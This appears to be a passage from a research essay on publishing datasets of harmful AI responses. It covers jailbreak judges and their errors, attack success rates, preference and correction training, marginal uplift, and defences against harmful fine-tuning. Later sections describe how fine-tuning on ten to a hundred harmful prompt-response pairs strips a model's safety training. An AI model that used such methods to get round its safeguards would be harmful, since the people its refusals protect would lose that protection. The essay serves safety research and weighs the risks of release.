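where $I_1$ is 1 if the first value exceeds the second and 0 otherwise, and $I_2$ is the same except that a tie earns 0.5. A yes-or-no judge that flags all four harmful responses and passes the safe ones, but also flags the empty promise, gets 0.75 for that prompt. If it misses one of the four harmful responses, it gets 0.

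| Judge | How it works | Overall score | Score on empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | Word overlap with the reference answer | 0.823 | 0.976 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o with a written rubric | 0.750 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench | GPT-4o with yes-or-no instructions | 0.730 | 0.506 |
| GPTFuzzer | Small trained classifier | 0.613 | 0.688 |
| PAIR | GPT-4o rating from 1 to 10 | 0.507 | 0.086 |
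| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 0.436 | 0.299 |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 0.430 | 0.292 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 0.392 | 0.331 |
| GCG keyword list | Searches for refusal phrases | 0.005 | 0.230 |

The language-model judges rarely mistook refusals for harmful answers, but they had trouble with responses that agreed to help and then provided nothing harmful. GPT-4o gave such responses an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though the JailbreakBench instructions explicitly tell the judge to classify them as safe. Several of the trained classifiers also missed harmful answers presented as educational examples of what to avoid.

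These scores differ from accuracy because a classifier scores 0 on a prompt unless it catches all four harmful responses. A classifier that caught each response 80% of the time, independently, would catch all four only 41% of the time. HarmBench's classifier scored only 0.436, yet it agreed with people on 82.5% of a separate set of labelled responses. The benchmark is good at exposing particular weaknesses but a poor guide to how often a judge will be wrong in practice.

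ROUGE's first place is odd, since it is an old measure that counts how many of the reference answer's words appear in the response. The design probably favours it, because a one-line refusal or an empty promise can't contain many words from a long answer. ROUGE also needs a harmful reference answer for every prompt, so a group that adopted it would use harmful responses in every test. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using ROUGE scores to label some of the training data for a new classifier, which doesn't need a reference answer when it runs. Trained on 300 examples in all, the classifier scored 0.896.

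For its own purposes, each team can check its judge on its own responses, and probably should. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise a judge's rate of missed harm by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. A judge that did well on a public set from 2024 may therefore do badly on a model that writes differently. Accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

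To compare judges, researchers need all of them to score the same responses against the same labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also runs five of its six judges on the same language model, so differences among those five can't come from one having a better model. Human labels are also not fully reliable. For *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that handle sound and video, three people labelled 500 responses and reached a kappa of 0.84. The majority vote of five language models agreed with the human majority at 0.78 on whether a response was harmful.

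### Checking a published attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack worked. Suppose a team tries an attack on 100 requests and saves one response to each. Judge A looks for refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. Judge B counts only responses that would help with the request. The numbers here are invented:

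| What the response does | Responses | Successes for A | Successes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees and gives usable help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Agrees and gives nothing useful | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Wanders off the subject | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Apologises, then gives usable help | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **50** | **30** |

For the same 100 responses, Judge A gives a success rate of 50% and Judge B gives 30%. If success means usable help, Judge B is right every time and Judge A is wrong about 40 responses. Somebody who sees only the two totals can't know this, because the judges might disagree about as few as 20 responses or as many as 80, and Judge B's lower figure could equally come from missing 20 real successes. Seeing the prompts wouldn't help, since all 100 are harmful.

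A little algebra shows what is missing. If $\pi$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge catches and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the expected reported rate is

$$r = t\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

For Judge A, $t = 20/30$, $f = 30/70$ and $\pi = 0.3$, so $r = 0.5$. A paper that reports only $r$ gives its reader one equation with three unknowns. The judge's error rates can also differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, but a judge makes different mistakes on each, so one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%.

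Researchers who have the responses can check an automated judge's labels and find out why it makes mistakes. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that take audio, compared a language model's judgments of 500 responses with those of human reviewers. The model overstated the danger, marking 226 responses as unsafe where the reviewers marked 186. It missed only 3 unsafe responses but raised 43 false alarms, all on responses that began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the subject harmlessly.

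The gap is sometimes much wider. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models and scored the responses with keyword matching, a trained classifier, and a language model following StrongREJECT's rubric. The average success rates were 68.3%, 20.0% and 26.8%, respectively. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight under keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest under the rubric (2.7%). When they read 50 of the final responses, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Neither the classifier nor the rubric was always stricter than the other. For another attack, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric.

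Their paper also shows how easily the necessary records get lost. The thesis it grew out of doesn't fully specify which responses each judge received. When an attack produced several responses, the three procedures chose among them differently, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in which responses were scored. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that judges score the same saved responses.

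Auditing a success rate reported in a paper requires the original responses, because running the attack again produces different text. If the new rate differs from the old one, the cause could be the judge, chance, a changed model or the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$, so an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time with 90 tries. New responses are better than old ones if the only question is whether the attack works on today's models. An audit doesn't need many responses. Eight attacks on 50 requests and three models make 1,200 cases.

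### Preference pairs and corrections

Developers also use harmful responses to train models to behave better. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and the model learns to write more like the preferred one. If both answers in every pair were safe, the model would learn very little about harm from the comparisons.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues generated several answers to each prompt with Llama-family models that they had trained on ordinary instructions. They generated one answer normally and ten more with greater randomness, then kept good answers that differed from one another. More than 28 annotators, working with AI assistance, labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs as safe or harmful and graded the severity of the harm. The annotators then made 166,800 comparisons between answers to the same question.

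The comparisons come in two forms. In one, annotators choose the better answer overall. In the other, they decide separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. For the request about a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the full instructions might win on helpfulness and the refusal on harmlessness, whereas a single ranking forces the annotator to trade one against the other. Each set of judgements trains its own scoring model. For helpfulness, a model $R$ scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ so that the probability of people preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

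$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(R(y_w, x) - R(y_l, x)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A second model learns from the harm comparisons. It also receives a label of +1 or −1 for each answer, because the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

The separate judgements worked better than the single ranking in their tests. The model based on Llama 2 beat its earlier version on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons after training on the separate judgements, and in 88.6% after training on the single ranking. The figure was 63.8% after training on BeaverTails, an older dataset from the same project. The gap between the two datasets can't be attributed to the quality of the answers alone, because their prompts and labelling also differ.

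The usefulness of a published preference set depends on its labels, and those in the best-known set have serious problems. Anthropic collected the harmlessness part of its 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset much as it did the red-teaming transcripts. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the other became the "harmless" choice. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations with these "harmless" replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer sensibly, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. The auditors classified the replies themselves, and other readers might draw the lines elsewhere, but they would have to draw them very differently to make the acceptable share much larger.

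Developers had used this dataset to train more than 200 models, so publication spread its faults widely, but publication also let outsiders audit the data and find those faults.

Some teams keep the prompts and replace the replies. In *Granite Guardian*, IBM's Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) took the opening prompts from Anthropic's dataset, had three newer models answer them and paid three people to label each of 7,000 prompt-reply pairs. The drawback is that few of the new replies may be harmful. In the next round, an early version of their guard flagged only 409 of 11,000 replies as unsafe, or about one in 27. Models without safety training would supply harmful replies faster, as they did for Yang and colleagues. The human comparisons are harder to replace, as are the careful labels used for guards.

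Correction training needs triples of a prompt, a harmful response and a better response. In *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) train small add-ons for a language model on such triples. One add-on, the router, identifies the kind of harm in a draft reply, and another rewrites the reply.

They built their triples entirely from public data. They took BeaverTails prompts with at least one safe and one harmful answer and paired each safe answer with each harmful one, so a prompt with three safe answers and four harmful ones gives 12 triples. PKU's SafeRLHF data has two answers per prompt, and they kept the prompts where one was safe and the other harmful. HarmfulQA has a safe and a harmful conversation for each question, and they took the first reply from each. They then relabelled everything with a Granite Guardian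 model, because the original labels didn't match their six kinds of harm. That left about 86,000 training examples.

The "corrections" are other answers to the same prompt, not repaired versions of the harmful response, which may be why the results are mixed. The router did well, with an F1 above 0.8 on all three datasets. But the trained correctors performed about the same as the Granite models they started from, which followed instructions and had no correction training. So this work is evidence that harmful responses help a model recognise kinds of harm, but weak evidence that a model needs them to learn to rewrite responses.

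A team could fairly easily make its own triples by collecting its model's harmful replies and having a safer model rewrite them. These would arguably be better than public triples, since the corrector would train on the mistakes it has to fix.

### Testing defences against harmful fine-tuning

A developer who trains a model on other people's data may end up training away its refusals, and researchers are looking for ways to prevent this. To test a defence, they have to train a model on the data that causes the problem, harmful prompts paired with harmful responses. Prompts paired with refusals would, if anything, make the model safer.

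*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who hide harmful examples inside ordinary training data, where guard models often miss them. The defence compares two reference copies of the model, one with its safety training intact and one that has lost it. If the unsafe copy assigns the next piece of text a much higher probability than the safe copy does, the text is probably harmful and the model should not learn from it. The method multiplies the usual training signal for each piece of text by roughly $(1-\eta)/2$. Where the copies agree, $\eta$ is near −1 and the signal is almost unchanged. Where the text looks harmful, $\eta$ is near 1 and the signal is almost removed.

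With openly harmful training data, the defence did very well. The figures are the percentages of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully after training:

| Model | HEx-PHI: no defence | HEx-PHI: defended | BeaverTails: no defence | BeaverTails: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87.8 | 2.1 | 62.5 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.5 | 3.9 | 64.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1 | 1.8 | 63.6 | 17.0 |

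The defence was less effective against hidden examples. It still gave the lowest rate in every combination of model and data, but the share of harmful prompts answered ranged from 1.3% to 75.4%. An and colleagues describe this as consistently preserving safety, which is too generous given the upper end of that range.

The experiment by An and colleagues uses both kinds of data. It needs harmful prompt-response pairs to simulate the attack, and more of them to create the unsafe reference copy. The final tests use prompts alone, 330 from HEx-PHI and 700 from BeaverTails, because they examine the responses the model writes after training. The reference copy learned from 2,500 harmful responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset chosen to avoid reusing data from the attacks and tests. When they cut the 2,500 responses to 500, the rate for Llama 2 on BeaverTails rose only from 14.3% to 15.1%, though with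 250 it reached 19.8%. Research of this kind can apparently be done with far fewer harmful responses than the big public datasets contain.

This research could also use private harmful responses. An and colleagues ran two rival defences themselves on the same harmful data, so their comparison would have been just as fair if nobody else could see that data, though outsiders would have had more trouble repeating it. If outsiders used a new set of harmful pairs, it might do less damage than the original and make a mediocre defence look excellent. A small shared set avoids this problem, as it does for guards.

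### Data needs by use

The last column asks whether a team with the prompts and an ordinary research budget could produce the rest of the data for itself.

| Use | Data needed | Can each team regenerate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring refusals on a new model | Harmful prompts | Yes, and the responses must come from the new model |
| Teaching refusals | Harmful prompts and safe answers | Yes |
| Writing new test prompts | Example prompts and descriptions of the harms | Yes |
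| Training a response guard | Harmful and safe responses with labels | Yes, though careful labels are expensive |
| Checking a judge | Harmful and non-harmful responses with trusted labels | Yes for a team's own judge; comparing judges takes a shared set |
| Checking a published attack success rate | The responses from that experiment | No |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers with human comparisons | The answers, yes; the comparisons only at high cost |
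| Correction training | Prompts, harmful responses and better responses | Yes |
| Testing defences against harmful fine-tuning | Harmful pairs for training and prompts for testing | Yes, but repeating a published comparison takes the same pairs |

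## Can a published harmful response help or hurt people directly?

A harmful response can hurt people even if nobody trains a model on it. Someone who wants to cause harm can follow any instructions it contains. The text itself can also be harmful, for example because it includes a real person's address, or because it is racial abuse that an annotator has to read after hundreds of similar pieces. Whether instructions help an attacker depends on how accurate they are and what the attacker could have found elsewhere, but harm from the text itself often depends on neither.

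Anthropic's 2022 list of reasons against release included offensive text and personal details. It did not include the risk that a reader might follow instructions in a harmful response, perhaps because models at the time gave poor instructions. This risk deserves more attention now that models are much more capable in chemistry and biology.

### Calculating marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

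$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{prompt, tools, response}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{prompt, tools})$$

"Tools" here means everything the person already has, including search engines, books, open-weight models and their own knowledge. The prompt appears on both sides because the alternative to publishing the responses is publishing the prompts alone, so any help from reading the prompt cancels out.

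A simple model makes it easier to see what the uplift depends on. Let $a$ be the chance that the person can get a correct answer with their own tools, $q$ the chance that the published response is correct, and $s$ the chance that someone with a correct answer manages to do everything else the plan requires. Suppose also that the person uses a correct answer whenever they have one, and that the two sources make independent mistakes. Then the chance of success is $as$ without the response and $[1-(1-a)(1-q)]s$ with it, so

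$$U = s \, q \, (1-a)$$

A published response greatly helps someone cause harm only if it is correct, they couldn't have got the answer otherwise, and the rest of their plan is feasible. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this with two requests. The common one is for an email impersonating a bank, which an open-weight model writes well. The rare one is a specialist question about a dangerous substance, which the same model nearly always gets wrong.

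| | Common request | Rare request, unchecked response | Rare request, expert-checked response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tools give a correct answer ($a$) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Published response is correct ($q$) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Rest of the plan works ($s$) | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Success without the response | 0.380 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Success with the response | 0.399 | 0.0049 | 0.0476 |
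| **Marginal uplift** | **0.019** | **0.0024** | **0.0451** |

The middle column probably overstates how much the response helps. A response from the same open-weight model would tend to repeat that model's mistakes, so the uplift would be closer to zero. It could be negative if the person believed a wrong answer and stopped looking. With a checked response, the person is 19 times as likely to succeed but still fails about 95% of the time.

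The total harm also depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does, so a small uplift isn't necessarily a small risk. An uplift of 0.019 among 1,000 would-be fraudsters means about 19 more frauds. An uplift of 0.0451 among ten people trying to make a weapon means less than half an extra success on average, but one success could kill a great many people.

### How good are the responses in public datasets?

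Several of the guards and defences described earlier used *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large dataset of 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs based on 16,851 prompts. The paper reports 333,963 labelled pairs because it counts each pair once for every annotator who labelled it, 3.34 on average. Annotators marked about 55% of the pairs as unsafe.

For the first release, of 30,207 pairs, Ji and colleagues generated the answers with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023 that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They increased the model's randomness to get several different answers to each question, which also makes mistakes more likely. The answers average 61 words, and an answer of that length from Alpaca probably wouldn't help anyone much with a dangerous technical project. The paper prints one about shoplifting, and most people would already know the advice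 it gives.

The unsafe label also covers a lot of text that couldn't help a criminal. One of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories is controversial topics, so a rude generalisation about a politician's supporters counts as unsafe. Annotators are also told to mark an answer as unsafe if it wrongly reassures someone that a large dose of salt is safe to eat. That answer could hurt a reader who believed it, but it wouldn't help an attacker.

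BeaverTails ranks answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as PKU-SafeRLHF does. Under its instructions, a more detailed and implementable answer to a question about a crime counts as more helpful, whether or not it is correct. Its annotators agreed on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons. A malicious reader who sorted the answers by helpfulness would find the ones that looked most thorough, with no guarantee that they would work.

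#### Measuring how useful a response looks

*Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a harmful response useful to someone without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 rewrote the responses from ten harmful prompt-response pairs in 16 versions each, one for every combination of four qualities: actionability (clear steps a person can follow), informativeness (relevant detail), coherence and conciseness. Twenty people then judged the 160 versions.

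Informativeness had the strongest relationship with the harm ratings, with a regression coefficient of 0.45. Actionability came next at 0.11, and the other two hardly mattered. Chan and colleagues therefore built a measure called HarmScore from the top two. One fine-tuned model scores actionability, $f_A$, from 0 to 1, and another scores informativeness, $f_I$, on the same scale. A refusal gets 0, and any other response gets

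$$\text{HarmScore} = \sqrt{f_A f_I}$$

This is a geometric mean, which gives a lower score than an ordinary average when a response is strong in one quality and weak in the other. A response with very clear steps ($f_A = 0.9$) but almost no relevant detail ($f_I = 0.1$) gets 0.3 instead of 0.5.

To test HarmScore, 27 graduate students labelled 360 responses as harmful or not. Its correlation with their labels was 0.726, about the same as a GPT-4o judge's (0.723). The correlation was 0.881 for chemical requests but only 0.424 for misinformation. Chan and colleagues explain that someone who asks for a misleading article wants the article itself, not instructions, so there are no steps to score. HarmScore also did worse than the GPT-4o judge on cybercrime, for the same reason.

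A response can have both qualities without being true, which makes uplift hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues put relevance ahead of correctness in their definition of informativeness, and people without specialist knowledge couldn't have noticed most technical errors anyway. HarmScore measures how useful a response looks to a layperson. This is useful to know because a plausible recipe may tempt somebody to try it, but a high score can't be treated as a value of $q$.

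#### Checking whether the answers are right

Checks against expert knowledge are much rarer. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many responses counted as successful attacks are hallucinations, meaning they contradict the request, drift off the subject, get the facts wrong or make no sense. Judges often miss a false fact in a fluent answer.

Mei and colleagues added 100 test cases to an existing benchmark and asked human experts to write reference answers to the questions about chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A language model without safety training compares each response with the reference answer, or relies on its own knowledge if there isn't one. For computer code, the test also runs the program in a sealed environment to see whether it does what the user asked.

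The experts wrote the reference answers, but a language model marks the responses against them, and Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make mistakes. An expert's correct answer to a question about weapons is also more dangerous than most of the model responses marked against it, so anyone who builds a benchmark this way should worry more about releasing the reference answers than the responses.

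Current models can supply far more information than Alpaca could, but they still make errors. The clearest recent account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 is open to the public and has filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those filters and is available only to vetted partners. Chemists who tested an early version without safety training reported arithmetic errors, estimates that changed when they asked again, and overoptimistic plans. The model also stated quantities it had invented as confidently as those it had found in a source, so the chemists had to recalculate them to tell which were which.

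A novice who reads an unchecked response about chemistry wouldn't know which numbers to trust, even if the response came from one of the best models of 2026.

### From a correct answer to a completed task

A person with correct instructions still has to carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much access to language models helps novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model reverse genetics (building a virus from its genetic sequence), using a harmless virus.

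The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff gave no participant a protocol or technical help.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). But with only nine successes, the trial was too small to detect any but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

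Other results lean towards a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people got through in the model group than in the internet group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore can't rule out a real benefit, but it makes a tenfold one very unlikely.

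#### Live help and static text

The trial is only indirect evidence about published responses, because its participants had live help from models. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. A published response can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment or explain what to try next, so it would probably help a novice less than the models in the trial did.

A published response could help more than a live model in one respect, because an expert could correct its errors before publication. The models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Their users ordered materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

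The comparison is also limited because Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. A laboratory trial is weak evidence about fraud or harassment, where a person may need only a computer and some text. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for learning sterile technique but wouldn't for writing a fraudulent letter.

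*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on written work. Biology novices answered difficult questions and worked on computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts working without AI on three of the four question sets that the experts had answered. The study was small, with one group of 10 people and another of 47, and involved no laboratory work.

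Zhang and colleagues also found that the models working alone often did better than novices who used them. For a question with a definite written answer, a novice might therefore do better to copy a model's reply than to discuss the question with the model. This weakens the argument that static text is always less useful than live help.

However, almost 90% of the participants in the same study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information from the models, despite the safeguards. If people can get this information so easily, $a$ is already high, and publishing the same answers adds little. The two studies are reasonably consistent if models are much better at supplying correct answers than at making an inexperienced person good at laboratory work.

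### When a published response would be worth having

Publication looks fairly safe so far mostly because the responses researchers have published are unchecked answers from weak models. Suppose a group with special access to a leading model, with its safeguards removed, published the model's answers to hard questions about weapons. Open-weight models couldn't reproduce those answers, and the public version of the model would refuse to give them. In the formula, $a$ would be low and $q$ would be much higher than for Alpaca, close to the case in the last column of the table.

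Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 show why such answers could matter. Anthropic thinks that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". For known chemical and biological weapons, it found that the model gives specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. For new ones, it judged that the model doesn't replace world-class specialists, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic expects the model could make an expert team faster and more likely to succeed.

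Some of this evidence comes from small exercises. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the first group, although their plans still ran into physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. In another, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours to do work that outside graders estimated would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

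These exercises measure long collaboration with a model, and Anthropic states that it deliberately didn't study single prompts and responses. It also found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. A one-page answer can't help as much as 16 hours with Mythos 5, but a published collection could include entire long conversations, which would preserve more of the help. Experts are also much better than novices at filling the gaps in a static answer and spotting invented numbers, so the poor results of novices in a laboratory are little reassurance about a reader with ten years of laboratory experience.

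The other way publication could add a lot is by giving readers a response that has already been checked. In the invented example, replacing an unchecked response with a checked one raised the uplift from 0.0024 to 0.0451, because the checked one was far more likely to be correct. A checked response also saves readers the work of verifying it, which the formula leaves out. That matters most for people who could carry out a plan but couldn't verify it, and for anyone who would have to run a slow or dangerous experiment to check the answer.

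Labels can help in the same way. A reader with harmful intentions could discard the refusals, sort the remaining responses by severity or helpfulness, and start at the top. BeaverTails has several answers to the same question, so the reader could also check where they agree, though answers from one model can easily share a mistake. Labels that recorded expert judgements of correctness would help far more, because the experts would already have separated usable answers from nonsense. Unfortunately, more accurate expert labels would make a benchmark for judges more useful to both researchers and attackers.

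I'd still expect the common case to look like BeaverTails, with short answers that anybody can replace.

### Text that is harmful in itself

Some text does damage without anyone carrying out a plan, and marginal uplift is the wrong measure for it. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022), a guide for people who work on natural language processing, identifies three groups at risk: the people the text describes, the people who work with it, and the people who read the resulting research. The guide also distinguishes harmful text that researchers deliberately look for from text they come across by accident. Harm datasets contain the first kind, which is more concentrated, but researchers can prepare for it.

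**Personal data.** A prompt that asks where somebody lives usually contains only a name. If the model has memorised the address, the response gives it to any stalker who reads it, and using it takes no skill. An invented address can also cause trouble, because someone may live there. Kirk and colleagues recommend removing identifying details before publication. This is one of the easier problems to fix, since a dataset rarely needs a real telephone number to show that a model disclosed one. Automatic filters miss some details, though, and prompts that name private individuals need the same treatment.

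**Abuse aimed at groups.** A racist response can hurt the people it describes even if every reader knows a machine wrote it. Kirk and colleagues warn that presenting such text without context can entrench stereotypes, and they cite research in which seeing false headlines made people more likely to believe them. They suggest replacing slurs and the names of groups with placeholders in published examples. That works well in a paper, but in a dataset for training a classifier it could remove the words the classifier has to learn. Releasing only the prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because many prompts in this category are abusive themselves.

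**Illegal material.** Sexual imagery of children is illegal to possess or share in most countries, whatever the purpose, so it can't be published in the ordinary way. Laws on written descriptions and on terrorist material vary more between countries. Kirk and colleagues think that child abuse and terrorism material probably need safeguards beyond those in their guide. Publishing the imagery isn't made acceptable by the fact that a determined person could find or generate something similar, and if a picture shows a real child, every further copy wrongs that child again.

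**Malicious code** belongs partly with instructions and partly with text that is harmful in itself. A person can copy a working program and run it without understanding it, so skill matters much less than it does with a chemical procedure. Code is also easy to check. Mei and colleagues' test runs it, and a response that passes is a working tool. Defenders get some benefit too, because they can study a published program and update security software to recognise it. A program could do damage within hours if it exploits an unrepaired flaw, but it adds almost nothing if everyone has already repaired the flaw.

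**Strain on annotators and readers.** Repeated exposure to harmful text can cause vicarious trauma (psychological injury from other people's suffering), and annotators get the most exposure. More than 70 people labeled BeaverTails, averaging several thousand safety labels each, not counting rankings. Kirk and colleagues advise research teams to explain the risks to people in advance, check on them regularly, limit how much they read, provide psychological support and debrief them at the end. Programmers can build and test their software on dummy text and use the real data only for training.

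Readers need simpler protection. Kirk and colleagues recommend placing a clear warning at least a page before the first example and including only as many examples as the argument requires. For a dataset, the equivalent would be to put a warning on the download page and keep harmful responses out of the preview.

Publishing harmful responses exposes more readers to them, but sharing one set with good human labels means fewer annotators have to read similar abuse. Kirk and colleagues don't make this argument about release, but they do recommend techniques that reduce new labelling.

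### How much the response adds to the prompt

These differences make a single rule for all harmful responses hard to defend. The table ranks kinds of content by how much the response adds, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement based on the evidence and arguments above, and nobody has measured it.

| Kind of content | What the prompt contains | What the response adds |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal sexual imagery | A description | The illegal material itself |
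| Working malicious code | What the program should do | A program that somebody can run |
| Real personal data | Usually a name | The private detail |
| Checked technical answers from a strong model | The question | A correct answer that few readers could obtain or verify |
| Abuse and misinformation | Often the insult or false claim | A longer and more polished version |
| Unchecked technical answers from a weak model | The question | Steps that may well be wrong |
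| Common requests | The question | Text that an open-weight model would write anyway |

The table doesn't rank the kinds of content by danger. A leaked telephone number adds a lot to the prompt but usually threatens one person, whereas a verified answer about a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. Abuse is hard to place in the table because the prompts vary so much. Withholding the response protects readers from nearly all of the abuse if the prompt is a neutral request for a joke about an ethnic group, but from much less if the prompt already contains three slurs.

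## Do published responses make it easier to train a harmful model?

Ganguli and colleagues most feared that somebody would use Anthropic's transcripts to train a harmful model. A response doesn't have to be correct to be useful for this kind of training. An inaccurate answer about poisons is of little use to a poisoner, but it may still help teach a model to stop refusing questions about poisons.

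### Why pairs suit fine-tuning

The usual way to change a model's behaviour with examples is supervised fine-tuning. Each example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the response the model should learn to write. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ after reading $x$. The penalty is large for a response that the model would almost never write, and training reduces it by making that response more likely.

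Suppose a safety-trained model starts its reply to a harmful prompt by agreeing to help only once in a thousand times. The opening of a harmful response then contributes about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the penalty. If training raises the chance of agreement to 90%, the contribution falls to about 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can change so quickly. Much of what training has to change is whether the model starts by agreeing, and a capable model can often continue from there using what it already knows.

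The formula is the same whether $y$ is a refusal or instructions for a burglary. Developers train on refusals to make models safer, and attackers can train on harmful responses to undo that work. A response-labelled dataset already contains both $x$ and $y$, and an attacker can use its labels to select the pairs with harmful responses. A prompt-only dataset has no $y$, so somebody must supply the responses before this kind of training can begin.

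When Ji and colleagues released BeaverTails, they warned that someone could theoretically use the dataset to train AI assistants "in a harmful or malicious manner", and they condemned any such use. Their licence forbids commercial use, but neither the licence nor the condemnation would stop someone willing to ignore them.

The worry is therefore reasonable. How much the published pairs would help an attacker depends on how many pairs the attacker needs and how hard they are to get elsewhere.

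### Ten examples

An attacker may need as few as ten harmful prompt-response pairs to train a harmful model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on small sets of such pairs. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could retrain only through OpenAI's paid service, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. They then gave each model 330 different harmful prompts, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

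The table gives the percentage of responses that received a 5. Before training, it was between 0% and 5.5% in all of these experiments.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful pairs | 88.8 | 50.0 |
| 50 harmful pairs | 87.0 | 80.3 |
| 100 harmful pairs | 91.8 | 80.0 |
| 10 specially written pairs with no harmful content | 87.3 | 72.1 |
| The ordinary instruction data behind Alpaca | 31.8 | 16.1 |

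Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs cost less than $0.20. For Llama 2, using 50 pairs instead of 10 made the training much more effective, but using 100 made no further difference. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training of that period made fairly shallow changes to a model.

Both models are now old, so the ten-pair result is mainly of historical interest. However, harmful fine-tuning still works on newer models of similar size. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on 100 harmful pairs. The models answered between 1.5% and 23.6% of harmful test prompts before training and more than 95% afterwards.

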